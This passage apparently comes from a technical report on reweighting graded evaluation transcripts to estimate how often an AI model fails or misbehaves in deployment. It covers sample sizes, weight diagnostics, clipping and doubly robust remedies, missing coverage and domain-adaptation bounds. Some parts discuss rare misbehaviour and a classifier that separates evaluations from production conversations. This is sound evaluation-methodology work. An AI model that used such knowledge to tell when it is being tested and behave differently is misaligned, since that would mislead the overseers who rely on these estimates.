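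KL is the average log weight over the target, so most target texts have a log weight near KL. The source produces such texts only about once in exp(KL) draws. A sample smaller than exp(KL) probably contains none of them, and so misses most of the target's probability mass.

In their theorem, an outcome between 0 and 1 and a sample of n = exp(KL + t) give an average absolute error of at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_Q(log w > KL + t/2)

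With n = exp(KL − t), the weights in the sample will usually average well below 1 if t is large enough. Both halves of the result need the log weight to be concentrated around its mean in the target, with a spread that is small compared with KL. Otherwise t has to be so large that the two sample sizes are far apart. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, later settled what happens between those sizes. If the spread of the log weight grows without limit, n must exceed exp(KL) by a factor that grows faster than the exponential of any fixed multiple of that spread.

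| Source and target | KL (nats) | Spread of log w in the target | exp(KL) | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, χ² = 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12 | 145 |
| 2,000 tokens, χ² = 0.01 | 10 | 4.5 | about 20,000 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 100 coin flips, 50% heads and 70% heads | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| Embedding, δ = 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Embedding, δ = 0.2 | 15.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 million | 2 × 10¹³ |

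For independent tokens, KL grows in proportion to text length, while the spread of the log weights grows only with the square root of length. As texts get longer, exp(KL) therefore becomes a better guide to the number of samples needed. It is a poor guide for the mixture of two styles described above. At 500 tokens, the average log weight for that mixture is about 2.5, so exp(KL) is about 12 samples, but half of the target texts have log weights around 5, and covering them takes about 150 samples.

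The result also gives only an order of magnitude. Reducing the first term of the bound to 0.1 requires n to be 10,000 times exp(KL), and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight. The lower limit applies to the worst-case outcome, so some outcomes need fewer samples. When the weights are divided by their average, the worst case is a property found only in target texts with unusually low weights. Few target texts have this property, but if the sample is too small, its estimated share is almost certain to be 100%.

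With 1,000 transcripts, exp(KL) equals the sample size when the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. If each token has a χ² of 0.01, a text reaches this divergence after about 1,400 tokens. For shorter texts, the second moment is still the safer guide, because Agapiou and colleagues' error bound holds without concentration. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives both sufficient and necessary sample sizes from the second moment for bounded outcomes. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) covers the case of an infinite second moment, where the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error stays moderate.

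### Diagnostics

In practice the evaluator has a list of weights and has to judge from it whether the estimate is stable. Three diagnostics are common.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation of the effective sample size formula, (Σw)²/Σw². The effective sample size is meant to compare the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance of an average over the same number of target examples. This comparison usually can't be computed, so the derivation approximates it twice and drops a remainder that involves the outcome. As a result, the formula gives the same value for every outcome, even though the same weights can produce an excellent estimate for one and a very poor estimate for another.

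The formula also never gives a value below 1, even if the true variance is infinite. In the embedding example with δ = 0.2, 1,000 source texts typically give a value of about 2, while the true second moment gives a value below one billionth. A value of 2 is low enough to cause alarm, but it can't be used to estimate how much more data would help.

**Largest weight share.** Chatterjee and Diaconis object to judging convergence by the estimated variance, because it is also small when the sample misses the heavy weights. In their simulation of the coin flips in the table, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, wrongly indicating that the estimate had converged. They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and requiring the average to be below a threshold such as 0.01. An evaluator with one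 set of transcripts has only one value of the share, which is noisier than the average.

**Pareto tail index.** Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. With 1,000 examples they use the top 95. The fitted index k describes how heavy the tail is:

- Below 0.5, the variance is finite, though plain weighting gets noticeably worse as k approaches 0.5.
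- Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the estimate is usable after smoothing.
- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical and the error estimates are unreliable.
- From 1 upwards, even the mean of the weights is infinite.

*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, which are best read as describing the sample at hand. The exact weights in the embedding example have finite moments of every order, so k tends to zero in the extreme tail, but at δ = 0.2 the top 95 of 1,000 weights would give a k well above 1. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend an outcome-specific index, which they compute from w√(1 + f²) when the outcome f can be zero. For a failure coded as 0 or 1, the factor √(1 + f²) is at most 1.41, so this index adds little when estimating a failure rate.

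### When all the diagnostics look good

All three diagnostics use only the weights of texts in the source sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which their own diagnostic fails. The source is uniform over a million texts, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That text has a weight of about 500,000, and every other text has a weight of 0.5. A sample of 1,000 source texts almost certainly misses the heavy one. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%, even though the sample is missing the text that holds half of the target's probability.

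Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, shows the same thing for neural samplers, which are models trained to draw from a known but intractable distribution. One sampler matched only one of the target's eight parts. Its effective sample size was 99% of the maximum, even though it missed 87% of the target's probability. Among samplers trained in the ordinary way, those that covered two of the eight parts scored 91% to 97% while missing 78% to 87%. Xu proves that the effective sample size carries no information about how much of the target is missing altogether. It does fall if the sampler covers every part but in the wrong proportions.

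An evaluator can use the target sample to look for missing weights, because

E_Q[w] = Σ q(x) w(x) = Σ p(x) w(x)² = E_P[w²]

The average weight over target texts should therefore equal the average squared weight over source texts. In the case of the million texts, the source sample gives 0.25 and the target sample gives about 250,000. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes a similar comparison for generative models of physical systems. The effective sample size computed from the model's own samples doesn't show when the model has dropped part of the target, but the one computed from target samples does. The paper counts the effort of obtaining target samples as a disadvantage, but an evaluator with 100,000 deployed conversations already has them.

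This check assumes that the classifier gives the missing texts a high weight. A classifier that is too simple or too heavily penalized gives nearly everything a weight close to 1, so the two averages agree and the other diagnostics also look good. The error rates of a stronger classifier can help detect this problem. If they imply a second moment of at least 81, as those of OpenAI's detector did for traditional evaluations, and the fitted weights on the same inputs have a second moment of 3, the fitted weights are wrong.

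### Remedies on one set of weights

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error of a weighted estimate into the bias from using inexact weights and the random fluctuation of the weighted average. Several remedies reduce the fluctuation by deliberately using inexact weights, which adds bias.

Suppose the deployed and evaluated texts fall into three kinds, and the evaluator has graded 1,000 source transcripts. The sample happens to contain 15 agentic tasks (long tasks that use tools) instead of the expected 20.

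| | Chat | Coding | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Share of target | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Exact weight | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| True failure rate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Graded transcripts | 805 | 180 | 15 |
| Failures among them | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The true failure rate in the target is 7.0%. The next table compares the methods described below, with standard errors in percentage points. The last column gives the value each method would approach with unlimited source data.

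| Method | Weights | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1, 1, 1 | 2.0% | 0.4 | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Exact weights | 0.5, 2, 12 | 5.8% | 2.2 | 288 | 7.0% |
| Self-normalised | 0.5, 2, 12 | 6.2% | 2.2 | 288 | 7.0% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.5, 2, 5 | 4.4% | 1.2 | 541 | 4.9% |
| Flattened, γ = ½ | 0.71, 1.41, 3.46 | 3.3% | 0.8 | 814 | 3.6% |
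| Relative, β = 0.1 | 0.53, 1.82, 5.71 | 4.5% | 1.3 | 535 | 5.0% |
| Doubly robust | 0.5, 2, 12 | 6.4% | 2.0 | 288 | 7.0% |

**Self-normalising** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

Σ w f / Σ w

Here the weights average 0.94 because agentic tasks are scarce in the sample, and dividing by that average raises the estimate from 5.8% to 6.2%. This self-normalisation keeps an estimated rate between 0 and 1 and cancels any constant factor in the weights. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it is usually harmless in large samples. The clipped, flattened and relative estimates in the table are also self-normalised.

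**Clipping** replaces each weight w with min(w, c). Before the weights are normalised, this lowers the estimated failure rate by E_P[max(w − c, 0) · f] on average. The reduction is largest when failures are concentrated among texts with large weights, as they are here. A rule by Ionides, described by Vehtari and colleagues, sets c to √n times the average weight, so c grows with the sample size n and the bias disappears in the limit. For these 1,000 transcripts, c would be about 30 and no weight would change.

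Pareto smoothing is a gentler version of clipping. It replaces the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted tail, so they stay distinct. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, it had less bias than clipping by Ionides's rule. Fitting the tail requires a range of distinct large weights, which the three values in the table don't provide.

**Flattening** raises each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. After normalising, the estimate describes a distribution proportional to p^(1−γ) q^γ, which lies between the source and the target. In the embedding example with δ = 0.2, flattening with γ = ¼ raises the effective sample size from almost nothing to 15%, but the weighted sample then represents a population shifted by 0.05, a quarter of the way to the target. Ackermann and colleagues flatten weights in reward modelling even though those weights are exact.

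Some methods for training language models take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the same as setting γ = 1/T. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias that depends on length. If two replies of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an average log ratio of 0.01 per token, their exact weights are 2.7 and about 22,000, but the geometric mean gives both a weight of 1.01. That may be acceptable when the aim is stable training, but an evaluator who did this would report something very close to the unweighted failure rate.

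**Relative ratios** divide the target density by a mixture of the source and target densities:

q/((1−β)p + βq) = w/((1−β) + βw)

The relative density ratio can't exceed 1/β. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues introduced it in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) because the accuracy of their divergence estimates depended on the largest value of the ordinary ratio w, which can be infinite even for two normal distributions. The relative ratio is smoother and easier to estimate, but converting it back into w brings back the instability. With β = 0.1, for example, relative ratios of 9.9 and 9.99 correspond to weights of about 890 and 9,000.

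Relative ratios are biased in much the same way as clipped weights when averaged over the source, but they are exact for graded texts drawn from the mixture. If an evaluator grades enough deployed conversations to make up 10% of the graded pool, the relative ratio with β = 0.1 is an unbiased weight that never exceeds 10. Its second moment is then also at most 10, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least a tenth of the pool. The deployed conversations alone would provide a sample of that size, but the source transcripts increase it if the distributions overlap.

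**Doubly robust estimation** adds a model m(x) that predicts the failure rate for each text. It averages the predictions over the target sample, then uses the weighted source grades to correct the model's errors:

(1/n_Q) Σ_target m(x) + (1/n_P) Σ_source w(x)(y − m(x))

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With estimated weights ŵ, and a model and weights fitted on other data, the bias is exactly E_P[(ŵ − w)(f − m)]. It disappears if either the weights or the predictions are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is at most the product of their two root mean squared errors. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) proves a finite-sample result with the same product for training a predictor, assuming that the estimated weights are bounded.

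In the table, the model predicts failure rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the 10% for agentic tasks is half the actual rate. Its predictions average 4.6% over the target, and the correction adds 1.8 points. The standard error falls only from 2.2 to 2.0, because a prediction of 10% is still far from a failure's grade of 1. Each agentic failure therefore enters the correction with a residual of 0.9 and a weight of 12.

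The outcome model helps more when the weights are clipped, because it makes up for part of what clipping removes. With weights clipped at 5 and not renormalised, the weighted estimate on its own would be too low by 2.8 points on average. With the doubly robust formula, the bias is 1.4 points and the standard error is about 1.0 instead of 2.0.

Clipping, flattening and relative ratios all raise the effective sample size in the table, but they also move the estimate away from the true value. The flattened estimate has a standard error of 0.8 points and is 3.7 points too low. An evaluator who tunes γ, β or c until the effective sample size looks large enough will get an estimate close to the unweighted one. Reporting the estimate over a range of settings is more informative. If the estimate keeps rising as the weights approach the exact ones, as it does here, the failures are concentrated where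 the source has little data.

### Rare misbehaviour

An estimated failure rate depends mostly on the failures, which may be very few. In the table, the three agentic failures contribute 62% of the weighted total. One more agentic failure would have raised the self-normalised estimate from 6.2% to 7.4%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 4.9%.

The effective sample size formula gives a better measure of the weighted estimate's precision when applied to the failures alone than when applied to all the transcripts. The 20 failures have weights that sum to 58 and squared weights that sum to 470, so they are equivalent to 58²/470, or about seven, equally weighted failures. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of that number, or 37%. The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 120 graded deployed conversations, whereas applying the formula to all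 the transcripts gives 288.

If failures are equally common at every weight, the relative standard error is about √(ρ/(n · f)), where ρ is the second moment, n the number of graded transcripts and f the failure rate. For a misbehaviour as rare as the one Williams and colleagues measured, about 35 per 100,000, a relative standard error of 50% requires about 11,000 graded transcripts even without a shift. It requires about 29,000 with a second moment of 2.56, and 1.7 million with the second moment of 145 for 500-token texts. A sample of only 1,000 transcripts has a 70% chance of containing no failures.

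Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, in which the aim is a small error relative to the true rate. The sample size it requires is roughly exp(KL_A), where KL_A is the divergence from the target's failures to the whole source. An identity in Beh and colleagues' proofs splits this into two factors:

exp(KL_A) = (1/failure rate in the source) × exp(KL from target failures to source failures)

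The source sample must therefore be large enough to contain failures, and larger still if those failures differ in kind from the ones in deployment. Beh and colleagues prove that the relative error vanishes only if the expected number of failures in the sample keeps growing. If the expected number is c, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−c).

Weighting can also be worse than sampling the target directly if the event is much rarer in the source. In the earlier example of tool access, the failure rate is about 0.06% in the source and 1.0% in the target. The failures are of similar kinds, so the formula gives about 1,900 source transcripts, whereas around 100 deployed conversations would contain one failure on average.

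Weighting has the advantage when the model fails more often on source texts than in deployment, as adversarial evaluations are designed to make it do. If the model fails on 10% of source texts and 0.1% of target texts, and the two sets of failures differ by 2 nats, the formula gives about 74 source transcripts, whereas it would take 1,000 deployed conversations to expect one failure. But the evaluation must include the kinds of text on which the model fails in deployment.

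## Texts that the source sample does not contain

Reweighting changes how much each graded transcript counts. If a kind of conversation occurs in deployment but not in the transcripts, reweighting cannot show how often the model fails in it, and the estimate usually looks the same as it would if nothing were missing.

### Three ways to be missing

Suppose users ask the model to manage their calendar in 5% of deployed conversations, but the evaluator finds no such requests among 1,000 graded transcripts. There are three possible reasons.

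| Calendar requests are | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible under the source | The test environment has no calendar tool | Grades from the target, or a different evaluation |
| Possible but unsampled | The test environment offers the tool in one run in 10,000 | In principle, more source texts |
| Present but hidden | The evaluator removed tool calls before computing the embeddings | A representation that includes tool calls |

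If the representation hides the requests, the evaluator can add another feature without collecting new transcripts. Otherwise, the remedy depends on whether the requests are impossible or just rare in the source distribution. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) makes this distinction for medical trials. A model can extrapolate to patients the trial could have enrolled but didn't, although the answer may depend heavily on the model. For patients the trial could never have enrolled, researchers need further assumptions or a narrower target population.

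A count of zero in a sample can mean that something is impossible or only that it is rare. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give an example in which all 15 sampled members of a subgroup received a treatment. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup could have gone untreated. But if 1% of the subgroup were untreated, a sample of 15 would include no untreated people 86% of the time. Telling these two cases apart requires background knowledge.

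Evaluators often have that knowledge, because they can read the code and instructions that produced the prompts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model, describes how the model's developers built synthetic tasks for training agents and kept only those the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. An evaluation built this way would contain almost no tasks that are beyond the model, and anyone who knew the filtering rule could work that out without reading any transcripts.

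Sometimes the missing texts combine features that each appear in the source sample. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) applies results from a trial of treatments for opioid addiction to a wider population. Its main difficulty was a lack of overlap for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use. A trial can include people with each of these characteristics but nobody with all of them. Similarly, an evaluation might include calendar requests and medical questions but no requests to schedule chemotherapy, and checking one feature at a time wouldn't reveal the gap.

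### Positive probability is not coverage

When a language model writes the source texts, there is a formal argument that no text is impossible. The model's last step, the softmax, turns a score s_v for each token v into a probability:

exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, whose exponentials are never zero, so every token and every string of tokens has a positive probability. The density ratio is therefore finite for any text.

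Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why these tiny probabilities carry so little information. Training severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a token that then occurs, so the model learns to give every token a little. They treat its output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part has 1% of the probability and there are 50,000 tokens, each token gets at least 2 × 10⁻⁷. A three-token command that the model would otherwise never write then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²¹. The evaluator will never sample this command, and its weight would mostly reflect the uniform part of the mixture.

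Many systems set even this small probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes rules that drop tokens below a fixed probability or below a fraction of the highest one. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then keeps only "Trump", so it cannot produce a document that begins with "Donald Duck".

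The same mismatch arises in reinforcement learning on an older policy's replies. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, excluding some tokens when sampling from the older policy violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training. Its developers record which tokens were excluded and exclude the same ones from the new policy. They can do this because they control the target distribution, whereas an evaluator can't choose what users ask.

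The softmax argument also does not apply to prompts that people or scripts write. For example, an evaluation script with 20 templates gives zero probability to any prompt that fits none of them.

### What happens to the weights

Let u be the target probability of all texts that are impossible under the source. The average weight then falls short of 1 by exactly u:

E_P[w] = Σ_{x: p(x)>0} q(x) = 1 − u

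Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove a version of this identity for systems such as online shops, where the old policy never recommended some of the products that a new one would. They also derive the bias. If f_U is the average failure rate among the missing texts, then

E_P[w f] = E_Q[f] − u · f_U

The weighted estimate therefore counts every missing text as a success. In their experiments, plain weighting did much worse when they shifted the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale, because it assigns zero to missing actions, and zero had changed from the worst possible reward to the best. Zero is also the best possible value for a failure rate, so the error always makes the estimate too low.

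Self-normalising divides the weighted estimate by the average weight, which replaces the assumption that missing texts never fail with the assumption that they fail as often as covered ones. Suppose u, the share of target texts missing from the source sample, is 5%, and the failure rate is 0.1% among covered texts and 20% among missing ones. The true rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. The plain weighted estimate is 0.095% on average, and dividing by the average weight of 0.95 raises it only to 0.1%. Self-normalising also makes the weights average 1, so their average no longer shows that texts are missing. The method that Sugiyama and colleagues introduced loses this evidence earlier, because it forces the weights to average 1 during fitting.

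Even the raw average may not reveal the gap. If the second moment of the weights is 2.56, as in the example of coding and personal advice, the average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.04, so an average of 0.95 could easily be due to chance.

The classifier's scores on the missing texts are also unreliable. The true ratio is infinite, but with no source texts nearby, the fitted ratio depends on the penalty and on when training stops. Zivich and colleagues describe a similar dependence on settings in their example with the subgroup of 15. A random forest with a minimum group size of 10 gave unremarkable probabilities, but a minimum of five could give a probability of zero, making the estimator divide by zero.

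Newer estimators have the same limitation. Antipov and colleagues assume in their derivation that both distributions have the same support. Their generative models satisfy this assumption automatically because they give every point a positive density. The estimated ratio is therefore finite even where one of the samples has no data.

None of these scores causes an error, because the estimate uses only the weights of source texts. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, point out that weighting remains well defined even when the ratio is undefined on part of the target. They add that two-sample tests can't detect this problem once the distributions differ in any way, because the test is then positive whether or not the source lacks part of the target.

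A doubly robust estimate uses the outcome model's predictions for texts missing from the source sample. No source grades are available to correct these predictions, so the bias is u times their average error. The doubly robust method did substantially worse when Sachdeva and colleagues withheld input features from the outcome model.

### Overlap with many features

Adding features to the representation can reveal missing texts but makes good overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study a condition called strict overlap. When the source and target samples are the same size, the condition requires every text's true probability of coming from the target to lie between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. With η = 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9. The error guarantees of many modern causal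 effect estimators require this condition, but reweighting a source to a target needs only the upper limit on the weights.

The condition looks like a restriction on individual texts, but it also limits the total difference between the distributions. With equal samples, the KL divergence can be at most

(1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η)

or 1.76 nats for η = 0.1, however many features there are. The divergence is also a sum with one term per feature, each measuring what that feature adds to the ones before it. With more features, the average term must therefore shrink. D'Amour and colleagues derive a similar limit on the average difference between the feature means.

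| Independent features | Average KL per feature, at most (nats) | Average gap in means, at most (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 768 | 0.0023 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.027 |

The limit on the means is looser if the features are strongly correlated. But 10,000 word counts that carry mostly separate information would have to be almost perfectly balanced between source and target.

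Adding features creates a dilemma, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also describes. It becomes more plausible that source and target texts with the same features have the same failure rate, but it also becomes easier to predict which sample a text came from, which reduces overlap. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that identifies the sample but isn't needed to make the groups comparable. For example, an evaluator could remove the date in the system prompt but keep information about tool access.

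Weighting can still be useful when strict overlap fails. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both samples, even a tiny difference in means violates strict overlap, because the log ratio grows without limit in the tails. In the earlier embedding example with δ = 0.05, strict overlap fails for every η, but the effective sample size is still 15% of the source sample.

### What a zero count can rule out

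If calendar requests make up a share p of the source, a sample of n independent texts contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. An evaluator who finds no calendar requests in 1,000 transcripts can say with 95% confidence only that such requests make up less than about 0.3% of the source.

Since these requests make up 5% of the target, their average weight is at least 0.05/0.003, or about 17. The weight has no upper limit, and is 500 if the source probability is 0.01% and infinite if it is zero. The evaluator also has no data on the failure rate for these requests, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

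Collecting more source texts is an inefficient way to find out. Even if calendar requests made up 0.3% of the source distribution, the evaluator would need about 3,300 transcripts to expect ten of them, and at 0.01% the evaluator would need 100,000. A random sample of 200 deployed conversations contains ten calendar requests on average.

The 0.3% limit also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If they all come from 20 templates, each of which produces only one kind of request, the limit rises to about 14%. An evaluator who searches for gaps by checking 100 clusters of texts for zero counts should also allow for the number of checks. Using a confidence level of 99.95% for each check, for instance, raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

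### Finding the uncovered texts

A good starting point is a plot of the held-out log weights, with one histogram for each sample. If the weights are exact, the target density at a log weight of s is eˢ times the source density. With samples of equal size, there should be about seven target texts per source text at a log weight of 2, and about 1,100 at a log weight of 7. A group of target texts at the far right with no source texts beside them is therefore consistent with the classifier, but the source sample provides no evidence of how the model behaves on them. But 50 target texts with no source texts nearby at a log weight of 2 would mean that the classifier has underestimated the ratio.

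*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study from New Zealand, uses such plots to decide which questions can be answered from its data. One question was what would happen if all non-attenders began attending services. Only 2–3% of non-attenders begin monthly attendance in a given year, and the density ratios for this scenario collapsed towards zero. Even with six waves of data and 62 baseline characteristics, the study concluded that this question couldn't be answered from the data.

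Next, the evaluator takes the target texts that the classifier scores as almost certainly target, clusters them by their embeddings and reads some from each cluster. If the texts in a cluster share only a date format, the evaluator can remove that cue and refit the classifier. Another cluster may consist of calendar requests. It's also worth clustering the whole target sample and looking for clusters without source texts, because a weak classifier may give an unfamiliar combination of features an ordinary score.

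Fang and colleagues automate the split with a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that the source texts occupy and flags target texts outside it. This reduces the number of texts that someone has to read, but the method can't detect a difference that the representation omits.

The uncovered share u is then the fraction of target texts in the uncovered clusters. The evaluator should define the clusters on one part of the target sample and measure u on another, so that chance features of the first part don't bias u. With 100,000 conversations and a u of 5%, the standard error is below 0.1 percentage points. The choice of cluster boundaries is likely to affect the estimate more than sampling error does.

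Finally, the evaluator grades a random sample from the uncovered clusters. The combined estimate is

(1 − u) · (weighted rate on covered texts) + u · (direct rate on uncovered texts)

where the weights come from comparing the source with the covered part of the target only. Fang and colleagues use the same decomposition to train classifiers. In a toy example, the source covered two of the target's four regions. Plain weighting found a good classifier when the labels in the other two regions happened to follow the pattern in the source, but it failed completely when they didn't. Their method worked both times, with one labelled target example per region.

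### Bounds instead of a point estimate

Without grades from the uncovered texts, an honest result is a range. If f_C is the failure rate on covered texts, the target rate lies between

(1 − u) · f_C and (1 − u) · f_C + u

With u = 5% and f_C = 0.1%, the target rate could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.1%. Collecting more source transcripts doesn't narrow this range, because its width is always u. To show that the target rate is at most 0.2%, the evaluator would need the uncovered share u to be about 0.1% or less.

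A few grades in the right place narrow the range quickly. The table assumes that the graders find no failures among the uncovered texts.

| Uncovered texts graded | Failure rate there, at most (95% confidence) | Target failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.34% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.14% |

Graders would need to grade about 1,200 randomly chosen deployed conversations to get 60 uncovered texts. If three of the 60 were failures, the uncovered texts would add about 0.25 points to the estimated target rate, more than twice as much as all other conversations combined. These figures treat f_C and u as known, so a full report would also include their sampling errors.

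When the uncovered share is large, the range may be too wide to use. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) used a trial that compared two text messages, one offering home testing kits for sexually transmitted infections and one offering walk-in tests. They tried to predict the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women, using only the trial's 1,016 men. Among the men, 53% of those offered kits got tested, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in tests. If we assume nothing about the effect on women and ignore differences in age, the effect at the clinic could be anywhere from −44 to +71 percentage points.

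They propose filling the gap with a model built from outside evidence, such as other studies or expert judgement, and accounting for the model's uncertainty. They argue that the usual shortcuts also fill the gap, but with a hidden assumption that women respond exactly as men do. Self-normalised weights similarly assume that uncovered conversations behave exactly like covered ones. Their approach recovered the right answer when the outside information was accurate, but they obtained that information from the trial's full data, including the women. An evaluator would have to find it elsewhere, which seems hard for a tool that nobody has used before.

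### Trimming the target

The evaluator can also drop the uncovered texts from the target and report, for example, that the model fails in 0.1% of deployed conversations that don't involve a calendar. This result is valid, but it isn't the failure rate for all deployed conversations. D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming generally changes the quantity being estimated, unless one assumes something like a constant effect across the whole population.

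A developer must still decide what to do about the omitted conversations. Zivich and colleagues observe that a clinic with results only for men must still offer women something, and that declining to decide is itself a decision. A developer who reports the trimmed failure rate and leaves the calendar tool on has accepted an unknown risk in 5% of conversations.

Trimming can also remove most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pooled texts with a target probability between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η, where accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. With an accuracy of 99% and η = 0.1, at most 10% of the texts remain. For the detector that distinguished OpenAI's traditional evaluations from production conversations, the limit is about 32%. A target defined by a classifier's score is also hard to describe, so it is better to trim by a property that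 people can check, such as which tools are available.

Dropping the feature that reveals the gap is worse. If Zivich and colleagues had left gender out of their comparison, the men in the trial would have seemed to cover the clinic's patients, provided the ages matched. An evaluator who removes tool access from the representation because including it reduces the overlap hides the gap in the same way.

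### New tools and products

A product launch can produce conversations unlike any in the source sample. Suppose the developer releases a calendar tool on Monday, and by Friday 5% of conversations use it. The graded transcripts, the weights fitted the week before and the effective sample size are all unchanged, so a report based on them shows no problem. Refitting the classifier on Friday's traffic can reveal the new cluster of conversations, but not how often the model fails in it. Another 100,000 transcripts from the old test environment would not reveal that failure rate either, because that environment has no calendar tool. Extrapolating from ordinary chat is also risky, because failures in chat may not predict failures when the model acts through tools.

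The developer can limit the damage by keeping u small. In experiments on choosing a new policy, Sachdeva and colleagues got poor results when they banned every action the old policy never took, but good results when they capped the total probability of those actions. A staged release applies a similar cap. If only 1% of conversations can use the calendar at first, those conversations can add at most one percentage point to the overall failure rate. The developer can grade a sample of them before expanding access. The graded conversations then become part of the source sample, so later evaluations can reweight calendar conversations like any others.

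## What domain-adaptation bounds can guarantee

Grading deployed conversations measures the failure rate directly, but it requires labels from the target distribution. Domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that studies predictors trained on one distribution and used on another, offers upper bounds on the target error that require labels only from the source. If such a bound were small, an evaluator could skip the density ratio and its unstable weights.

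### The bound and its three terms

The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and it applies to yes/no decisions. Take a filter h that decides whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Graders have labelled each test request with the right decision, and the filter's error is the share of requests on which it decides otherwise. Let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be its errors on the source and the target, and let H be the class of filters under consideration, such as all those that one neural network could represent with different parameters. Then every filter in H satisfies

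ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

The middle term concerns disagreements. Any two filters in H disagree on some set of requests, and that set may be more common in one distribution than in the other. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such difference:

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all h and h′ in H

Half of it can't exceed the total variation distance, which allows for every event instead of only these disagreements. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter in H achieves on the two distributions:

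λ = min [ε_P(h) + ε_Q(h)], over all h in H

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the filter with the lowest combined error.

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence, so Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q).
3. On the source, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*).

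Combining the three gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

A simpler bound in the same paper uses the total variation distance and replaces λ with the average difference between the right answers in source and target, which is zero under covariate shift. However, no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the total variation distance for arbitrary distributions. Restricting the distance to disagreements within H makes it possible to estimate, but adds λ to the bound.

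Source labels are enough to estimate the first term of the HΔH bound, and unlabelled texts from both distributions are enough to estimate the second. Estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier.

Estimating the divergence from m texts per distribution also adds a margin for sampling error:

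4 · √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m)

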